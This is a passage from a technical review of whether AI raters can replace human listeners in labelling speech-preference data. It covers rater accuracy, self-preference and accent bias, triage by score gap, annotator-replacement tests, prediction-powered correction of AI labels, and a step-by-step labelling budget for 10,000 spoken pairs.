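Ji and colleagues report that WavReward was 91.5% accurate, compared with 55.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they built it from, and that it won by a margin of 83% when people compared the two as evaluators. These results measure how well WavReward rates replies, so they don't show that a voice assistant trained with it would sound better to listeners. Its accuracy may also be lower on real replies, because a history lesson delivered angrily is easier to mark down than a competent reply that is slightly too brisk.

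### Are AI labels as good as human ones?

The most direct test would be to train the same speech model twice, once on listeners' labels and once on AI labels for the same pairs, and then ask new listeners to compare the two models' speech. None of these three projects reports such a test. Broukhim and colleagues' review, which covers work up to March 2025, doesn't describe one for speech either.

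*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on text. Models trained on AI labels did about as well as models trained on human labels, which is one reason to think AI labels might work for speech.

The result may not carry over to speech for two reasons. First, a text model reads the same words as a human rater, but an audio model may make little use of the voice, as GPT-4o did in Miller and colleagues' test. Second, many speech labels come from models that read transcripts. Even if those labels matched human readers' choices perfectly, they would be wrong whenever listeners preferred a different answer.

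The systematic review argues that human preferences remain "irreplaceable" for the best performance, and gives two examples from industry. Step-Audio's developers combined AI judgments with human ratings of instruction following, naturalness and safety. Google's music generator MusicRL used automatic scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the written request, and human comparisons for overall preference.

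These examples show that two well-resourced teams thought human labels were worth paying for, but not how much worse the systems would have been without them. A result from MusicRL is more informative because the automatic score for how well the music matched the request fell as listeners' ratings rose. A developer who watched only that score would have thought the system was getting worse.

### AI raters judging AI-made speech

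The same companies often make both speech systems and AI raters, so a rater might favour voices from its own family. Huo and colleagues found no sign of this in raters built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Broukhim and colleagues' study allows another check, because two of its AI raters scored the same answers in four voices, one of them from Qwen3-TTS. The table shows how far each rater's average was above the listeners':

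| Voice | Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro, female | 11.8 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Kokoro, male | 11.0 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| Chatterbox | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-TTS, female | 15.6 | 9.5 | 6.1 |

The difference between the two raters is smallest in the last row, where it should be largest if the Qwen rater favoured the voice from its own model family. With only 60 clips per voice, this doesn't rule out a small preference.

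AI raters from different companies may also overlook the same faults. In the first two columns, both AI raters overrated the Qwen voice by more than they overrated the others. Listeners scored that voice's sound quality 18.5 points below the original Kokoro voice's, so they may have marked its answers down for faults that neither AI rater penalised as heavily. However, different people rated each voice, and the 17 who heard this one may simply have been harsher. If AI raters do overlook the same faults, a developer can't find those faults by having one AI rater check another.

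Evaluation can also become circular if a developer uses the same rater to label the training data and test the model. In the worked example, training on AI labels made the longer answer much more common, although most listeners preferred the shorter one. The biased AI rater prefers the trained model's answers to the original's 52% of the time, but listeners prefer them only 47% of the time, so a test using the AI rater would show a small improvement where listeners heard a small decline. Meta's researchers avoided this problem by having people compare the responses, and Wu and colleagues partly avoided it by using factual questions and human readers.

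### Whose preferences disappear?

AI labels still reflect human preferences, but often those of the people who wrote the AI's instructions. Wu and colleagues prompted Mistral to make its improved replies short, informal and "a bit funny and cheerful." Some users would like that style and others would find it irritating, but nobody asked users which they preferred. Every new reply Mistral wrote for the data set followed the same instructions.

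Preparing the data can also remove information about speakers before any rating takes place. Wu and colleagues discarded users' recordings to protect their privacy and recreated the users' side of each conversation with TTS. They note that this removed the speakers' identity and subtle features of their speech. They also removed conversations where the speech recogniser repeatedly made mistakes. If the recogniser makes more mistakes with a particular accent, people with that accent will be under-represented in the training data, even if the AI rater is fair.

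#### Accents and languages

AI raters may do worse in less widely used languages. GPT-4o-Audio matched Manakul and colleagues' annotators on synthetic English but not on Thai. However, the English task was about naturalness and the Thai one about pronunciation, so language may not explain the whole gap. Huo and colleagues' reassuring result on accents covers only North American and British speech, where we would least expect a problem.

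Broukhim and colleagues note in their review that most studies of preference learning for audio use English or Mandarin, and that cultures differ in how much emotion sounds appropriate or professional. An AI rater that has learned one culture's norms could penalise an ordinary delivery from another, and a speech model trained on its labels would learn to avoid that delivery.

WavReward's data cover accent, age and language, among other features of speech. That helps a model recognise variety, but the experts who scored the replies decided which were suitable. An older user might disagree with them about whether slow, gentle speech is considerate or patronising.

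#### Older and hard-of-hearing listeners

A single naturalness score can't serve all listeners, because a person with hearing loss might reasonably prefer a slower, clearer voice that other people find unnatural. Seed-TTS learned to produce roughly that kind of speech, which its developers had good reason to count as a fault for a general audience.

The main study offers little evidence about what older or hard-of-hearing listeners prefer. Its audio group of 46 people, aged 20 to 72, was too small to compare age groups reliably, and the background questions it lists don't include hearing. An AI rater that matches this panel could therefore be a poor guide to what those listeners want.

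#### Disagreement

People who hear the same recording often give it very different scores. Based on the variances in the earlier table, one listener's score for a clip typically differed from the clip's average by about 23 points. Each person scored each clip only once, so the data can't separate differences in taste from inconsistency in a listener's own scoring.

Suppose 60% of listeners prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. Human labels give A a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.41, which accurately reflects that split. An AI rater that chooses A 95% of the time agrees with the majority, but its labels give A a lead of 2.94. A reward model trained on those labels learns a clear difference in quality where listeners only differ in taste.

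Human labels don't automatically protect the minority either. With the same penalty as before, the model would choose A 88% of the time after training on the human labels and almost always after training on the AI labels. In both cases, people who prefer B would mostly get A. But a developer with human labels can see the split, which one AI model's labels don't show, and offer users a choice.

Repeated ratings from one model, like the ten per prompt that Broukhim and colleagues collected, don't reliably show how people's tastes differ, because any spread among them could come from randomness in the model's output.

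#### Human panels are narrow too

Replacing a human panel with an AI rater reduces diversity only if the panel was diverse. The main study's raters all lived in the United States, and most were White (63%) and native English speakers (88%). The researchers warn that training on labels from a panel like theirs could "systematically devalue non-Western speech patterns, accents, or dialects." Zhang and colleagues' panel was also narrow, because it came from one firm in China.

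The developers of an AI rater can't say whose preferences its scores reflect. It has learned from a much wider range of people than either panel included, so it could conceivably represent some groups better, but that doesn't mean it does. With a human panel, we at least know who took part and can recruit people from missing groups.

Broukhim and colleagues have released their recordings, so other researchers could play the same clips to listeners in India or Nigeria, or to people over 70, and measure how closely the existing AI scores match each group's ratings.

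## How can AI and human labels be combined?

A team that can't afford to have people judge every pair of answers must decide which pairs get more human judgments. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using an AI rater's scores to decide, a practice called triage. Fewer people judge a pair if the AI gives its two answers very different scores, and more people judge it if the scores are close.

### When the AI sees a clear difference

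The suggestion comes from a correlation. For each of their 100 prompts, the researchers took the gap between the AI's average scores for the two answers, ignoring which was higher. They compared it with how closely people agreed on that prompt, measured by the single-rater ICC. Wider gaps went with higher human agreement for all three model families. These are the Spearman correlations:

| | Audio | Text |
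|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio / GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 0.32 | 0.29 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, but the AI gap only weakly predicts human agreement on a single prompt. If we pick two prompts at random, the one with the wider AI gap will have the higher human agreement about 58% of the time when the correlation is 0.23 and 64% of the time when it is 0.40, compared with 50% by chance. These figures assume roughly bell-shaped data.

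The correlations also don't depend on whether the AI and the listeners preferred the same answer. If an AI rater confidently chose the answer that listeners thought was much worse, the result would still count as evidence for triage.

Broukhim and colleagues then sorted the prompts into five bands by AI gap and drew human ratings at random to see how often one person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel:

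| AI gap, audio | Prompts | One rating matches | AI gap, text | Prompts | One rating matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19 | 52% | 0–3 | 20 | 49% |
| 1–2 | 17 | 57% | 3–5 | 20 | 56% |
| 2–4 | 23 | 54% | 5–11 | 20 | 59% |
| 4–9 | 20 | 60% | 11–23 | 20 | 64% |
| 9–82 | 20 | 76% | 23–74 | 20 | 78% |

In audio, only the widest band differs clearly from the others, and a gap of 8 points is hardly more informative than a gap of 1. The number of raters needed before the winner stopped changing follows the same pattern, averaging 2.3 in the widest audio band and between 3.3 and 4.0 in the others.

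The panel is an unreliable standard, because it had only eight to ten people and a second panel would often have picked a different winner. Its average also includes the rating being tested. If nine people scored two answers at random, each would still match the panel's average about 61% of the time, because their own scores are part of it. Agreement in the narrowest bands is even lower, presumably because people who scored both answers equally count as misses. This overlap between rater and panel matters most when the panel is closely divided, so a few ratings on a close pair are less reliable than the table suggests. It doesn't explain why agreement was higher in the widest band.

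### How much does triage save?

The researchers propose using two raters instead of three for prompts with an AI gap above 9 points in audio or 23 in text. They put the saving at about 33% "on triaged prompts", meaning those with two raters, but only a fifth of the prompts qualify. For 100 prompts, the rule needs 20 × 2 + 80 × 3 = 280 ratings instead of 300, a saving of about 7%, or $9 at 45 cents per audio judgment.

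If a share q of the pairs qualifies, and those pairs get m raters instead of b, the share saved is

q × (1 − m/b).

The saving can never exceed q, so the easiest way to increase it is to include more pairs with obvious differences. These would be common when comparing an early prototype with a finished product, but rare when comparing two good voices. The saving also grows with the usual number of raters. It would be about 16% with nine raters for ordinary pairs and two for wide-gap pairs. Lowering the audio cut-off from 9 points to 4 would double the saving to about 13%, but one person's rating matches the panel's only 60% of the time for the pairs this would add.

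The cut-offs of 9 and 23 points may not work elsewhere. The researchers derived them from the same prompts they used to estimate the benefit, and apparently from the OpenAI models' scores. Gemini and Qwen spread their scores more widely, so many more pairs would pass a fixed cut-off. A team could instead select the 20% of pairs with the widest score gaps.

Asking a third person only when the first two disagree is simpler and saves more human judgments, without an AI rater. Zhang and colleagues did this and needed an average of 2.49 judgments per pair, 17% fewer than if they had always asked three people. If nobody calls a tie, the majority is always the same as with three people, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

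### Does a wide gap mean the right winner?

A team could save much more by accepting the AI's label when the gap is wide. That requires evidence that the AI picks the right winner, which the triage analysis doesn't provide. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI picks the right winner on a related task. Audio-language models wrote descriptions of how a person was speaking, and 13 listeners heard each recording and chose the better of two descriptions. Three text models scored the same descriptions from 1 to 10.

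The AI panel preferred the same description as most listeners in 85.9% of the 99 pairs where its scores differed. Agreement rose with the size of the difference:

| AI score gap | Pairs | Agreement with listeners' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 15 | 73.3% |
| Second | 20 | 80.0% |
| Middle | 24 | 87.5% |
| Fourth | 25 | 92.0% |
| Largest | 15 | 93.3% |

The groups are small. The first figure is 11 of 15 pairs and the last is 14 of 15, so the true rates could easily differ from these by ten points or more. Still, the steady rise suggests that the gap helps show which AI labels to trust.

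The result may not carry over to pairs of spoken answers. The text models were not given the recordings. They checked each description against existing notes on the speaker's accent, pitch, emotion and so on, which served as an answer key. An AI rater comparing two new recordings has no such notes.

Averaging scores from several models also made the gap between the two descriptions' scores more usable, because there were fewer ties. Qwen3-32B, one of the three models, gave both descriptions the same score in 35 of the 100 pairs, while the average over three runs of each model tied only once.

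A wide gap between an AI rater's scores can still reflect a consistent bias. For example, a rater biased toward wordy answers may score a wordy answer far above a better plain one. If people review only the pairs with close scores, they will miss this error.

### Training an AI rater from 315 human-labelled comparisons

Human labels can also improve the AI rater. *SpeechCritic* (September 2026), by several of the researchers who audited AI raters for acoustic shortcuts, does this with a small set of human comparisons. Raters compare two foreign-language versions of an English utterance, overall and on five qualities.

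Twenty native Japanese speakers who also understood English judged the main set, and most comparisons received three votes. The researchers used 315 comparisons for development and kept 290 for testing. The development set contains roughly 1,200 votes on the overall winner.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best off-the-shelf model, rated individual qualities as tied in only 19.8% of its judgments, compared with 55.1% for people. The researchers tried to correct this gap in three steps.

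First, they selected acoustic measurements that matched listeners' judgements. For each of 14 candidates, they calculated the difference between the two versions and checked whether it predicted the listeners' majority verdict on comparisons not used in the fit. For four qualities, at least one measurement beat a baseline that used only how common each verdict was. The best measurement for timing combined the recording's length with the rise and fall of its volume. The best for Japanese pronunciation was a speech recogniser's character error rate. No measurement worked for audio artifacts, not even UTMOS.

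Second, they converted each measurement into probabilities. If Δ is the difference between the two versions on a measurement, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across the development set, then

(P(A), P(tie), P(B)) = softmax(α + β(Δ − μ)/σ),

where α and β each contain three numbers fitted to the human verdicts, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A small difference in timing might become "20% A, 65% tie, 15% B".

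Third, they gave Gemini these probabilities as hints alongside the recordings and asked it to label 11,824 new comparisons. Gemini could overrule a hint. After they removed badly formatted and low-confidence answers, 9,797 labelled comparisons remained for training.

#### Did the hints help?

On the test set, the hints raised Gemini's agreement with people on individual qualities from 42.3 to 48.5 in macro-F1, which gives A, B and ties equal weight so that a model can't score well by always calling a tie. The average difference between Gemini's tie rates and people's fell from 35.2 to 24.8 percentage points.

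The hints didn't improve Gemini's accuracy in picking the overall winner, which was 71.3% without them and 69.9% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. They would help a developer who needs to know why one version is better, but might not help one who needs only the winner.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a much smaller open model, on Gemini's verdicts and explanations. Adding more AI labels made little difference. The model picked the overall winner with 69.0% accuracy after training on about 2,000 comparisons, 70.8% after about 5,900, and 67.8% after all 9,797, and results varied by up to about two points between training runs. Beyond the first 2,000 comparisons, label quality seems to have mattered more than quantity.

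One of the best versions first learned to imitate a teacher model, then went through reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded the right overall verdict. Its overall accuracy was 73.9%, with 85.9% on comparisons where at least 80% of listeners agreed and 56.9% on the rest.

The researchers compare these results with a human reference of 85.8%, which they acknowledge is optimistic. It is too high for this comparison because it measures how often one listener matches a majority that includes their own vote. Three listeners guessing at random would score 75% on it. All three listeners agreed on 160 of the 276 test comparisons with three votes, so any two listeners picked the same winner about 72% of the time. A new listener would probably match the majority between 72% and 78% of the time, which puts the trained judge close to the level of one person.

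The researchers repeated the process in Spanish, using 307 development comparisons. A judge trained only on Japanese picked the winner in 65.9% of the Spanish comparisons, and one trained on Spanish did so in 66.0%, so a second round of AI labelling made almost no difference here.

They also asked several trained judges for 20 verdicts on each comparison, to see whether a judge is more likely to be right when its verdicts agree. When a comparison the judge got right was paired with one it got wrong, its verdicts were more consistent on the one it got right 58% to 68% of the time. Consistency is about as weak a signal for triage as the score gap.

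### Testing whether an AI rater can replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* offers a standard for deciding when it is acceptable to stop using human raters for part of a dataset, based on comparing the AI with each rater in turn.

The researcher sets one listener aside and checks, pair by pair, whether the AI or that listener is closer to the remaining listeners' labels. Let ρ_f be the share of pairs on which the AI is at least as close as the listener, and ρ_h the share on which the listener is at least as close as the AI. Pairs where they are equally close count towards both. The AI beats that listener if the data rule out, at the usual level of significance, that

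ρ_h − ρ_f ≥ ε.

The margin ε allows the AI to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every listener, and the test supports replacing the listeners with the AI if the AI beats at least half of them.

Suppose a listener judged 100 pairs. The AI was closer to the other listeners on 18, the listener was closer on 22, and they were equally close on 60. Then ρ_f is 0.78, ρ_h is 0.82, and the difference is 0.04. That is within a margin ε of 0.1, but 100 pairs aren't enough to rule out a true difference outside the margin (p = 0.17). With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the AI would pass (p = 0.03), before any correction for testing several listeners.

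Few speech studies collect that many judgments from one person. Broukhim and colleagues' listeners judged 20 pairs each. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a project on language-model reasoning, 288 people rated ten pairs each. This was too few per person to count how many people the AI beat, so the paper dropped that count and reported only how often the AI matched or exceeded a person on average.

*AltRA-Test* checks whether a panel of people and an AI agree with one another nearly as well as a panel of people alone. It can be used even when different people label different pairs, and about 100 labelled items are often enough.

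Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the AI share, such as preferring the louder of two identical recordings. An AI that matches the average listener could also fail to match a particular group, and *AltRA-Test* has separate versions to check for this.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Sometimes a team needs only an average, such as how often listeners prefer a new voice to the old one. In that case, it can use AI labels even if they are biased, as long as it measures the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that makes no assumptions about how the AI works. For an average, the estimate is

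θ = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)).

The first term is the average AI label f over a large set of N pairs. The second term is the average difference between the human label y and the AI label f over a separate, smaller set of n pairs that have both labels.

Suppose an AI rater prefers the new voice in 58% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 other pairs chosen at random, the AI prefers the new voice in 57% and human listeners prefer it in 51%. The AI's rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate of listeners' preference on the 10,000 pairs is 58 − 6 = 52%.

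The correction removes the bias, but it also adds noise from the 400 pairs. If the AI often disagrees with people, the result can be less precise than ignoring the AI altogether. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the AI labels in both terms by a number λ chosen from the data. At λ = 1 the formula is unchanged, and at λ = 0 only the human labels count. This is how the example works out for different levels of agreement between the AI and listeners on the 400 pairs:

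| Same winner | Margin, human labels alone | Margin, basic correction | Margin, best λ | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±4.9 points | ±5.4 | ±4.5 | 473 |
| 80% | ±4.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.9 | 615 |
| 90% | ±4.9 | ±3.2 | ±3.0 | 1,063 |

When AI labels agree with human labels 70% of the time, 10,000 AI labels are worth only about 73 extra human labels, compared with more than 600 at 90% agreement. The best general-purpose model achieved about 70% agreement on Zhang and colleagues' naturalness pairs.

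The human sample must be random, so the close pairs from a triage system can't be used. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also states that the AI must be independent of the human sample. A team that tuned its AI rater on its human labels therefore needs fresh human labels for the correction, or a variant such as *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which is designed for using one small sample for both tuning and correction.

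The method corrects an average but doesn't change individual labels, so it can't clean up a training set and is better suited to evaluation. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also covers logistic regression, so in principle it could correct Bradley–Terry scores for a group of speech systems. No published study seems to have applied either this method or the alternative annotator test to speech preference labels.

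### Labelling 10,000 spoken pairs

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs of spoken answers and wants to know which answer in each pair listeners prefer. Having two people judge each pair and a third settle disagreements would take about 24,900 judgments and cost around $11,200 at 45 cents each. The following procedure would roughly halve the cost but get some labels wrong.

1. Decide which judgments need a listener. Ordinary software can measure speaking rate, which GPT-4o-Audio could barely judge better than chance. If the question is whether a reply suits the user's mood, people should label everything, because the best AI rater in Miller and colleagues' test was right only 65% of the time. Labels from people who read the answers are no substitute, since readers and listeners preferred different answers on some prompts.

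2. Set all the clips to the same loudness and trim the silence at both ends.

3. Pick 500 pairs at random and have three people listen to each, with the order of the answers balanced. This takes 1,500 judgments and costs about $680. Ask for scores as well as a choice, to keep the strength of each preference. The listeners should resemble the product's users, since an AI rater that matches a narrow panel may not match anyone else.

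4. Use 200 of these pairs to choose the AI rater, its instructions and the format of the audio files. Two hundred pairs are about enough to tell a rater that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Run every pair in both orders.

5. Use the other 300 to decide whether the AI rater is good enough. *AltRA-Test* suits this design, because each person will have judged only some of the pairs. Report how well the listeners agreed with one another too. Then look at the pairs where the AI and the listeners disagreed, and check whether the AI leans towards longer answers, cheerful voices or a particular accent. If the AI rater fails, it is better to have people label fewer pairs than to have the AI label them all.

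6. Have the AI rater judge the remaining 9,500 pairs in both orders, and accept its label only when the same answer wins both times. Send the rest to people, two at first and a third if they disagree. If the rater performs like Gemini 3 Flash did on naturalness, about 4,000 pairs will go to people and the AI will label about 5,500, of which roughly 950 will be wrong.

7. Have people judge a random 300 of the labels that the AI rater settled. Without this check, no listener would ever hear the pairs on which the AI is confidently wrong. The total so far is about 12,200 human judgments, or $5,500, and somewhat more if the close pairs cause more disagreement than usual.

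8. Record where each label came from. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns against presenting predicted listener scores as real ones, because nobody actually held those opinions. The same applies to preference labels. If the AI labels later turn out to favour one kind of voice, the team can find and remove them.

9. After training, ask new listeners, not the AI rater that supplied the labels, to compare the model's speech with the original's. If the team wants to use AI labels to make the result more precise, it can correct them with a random sample of the listeners' judgments.
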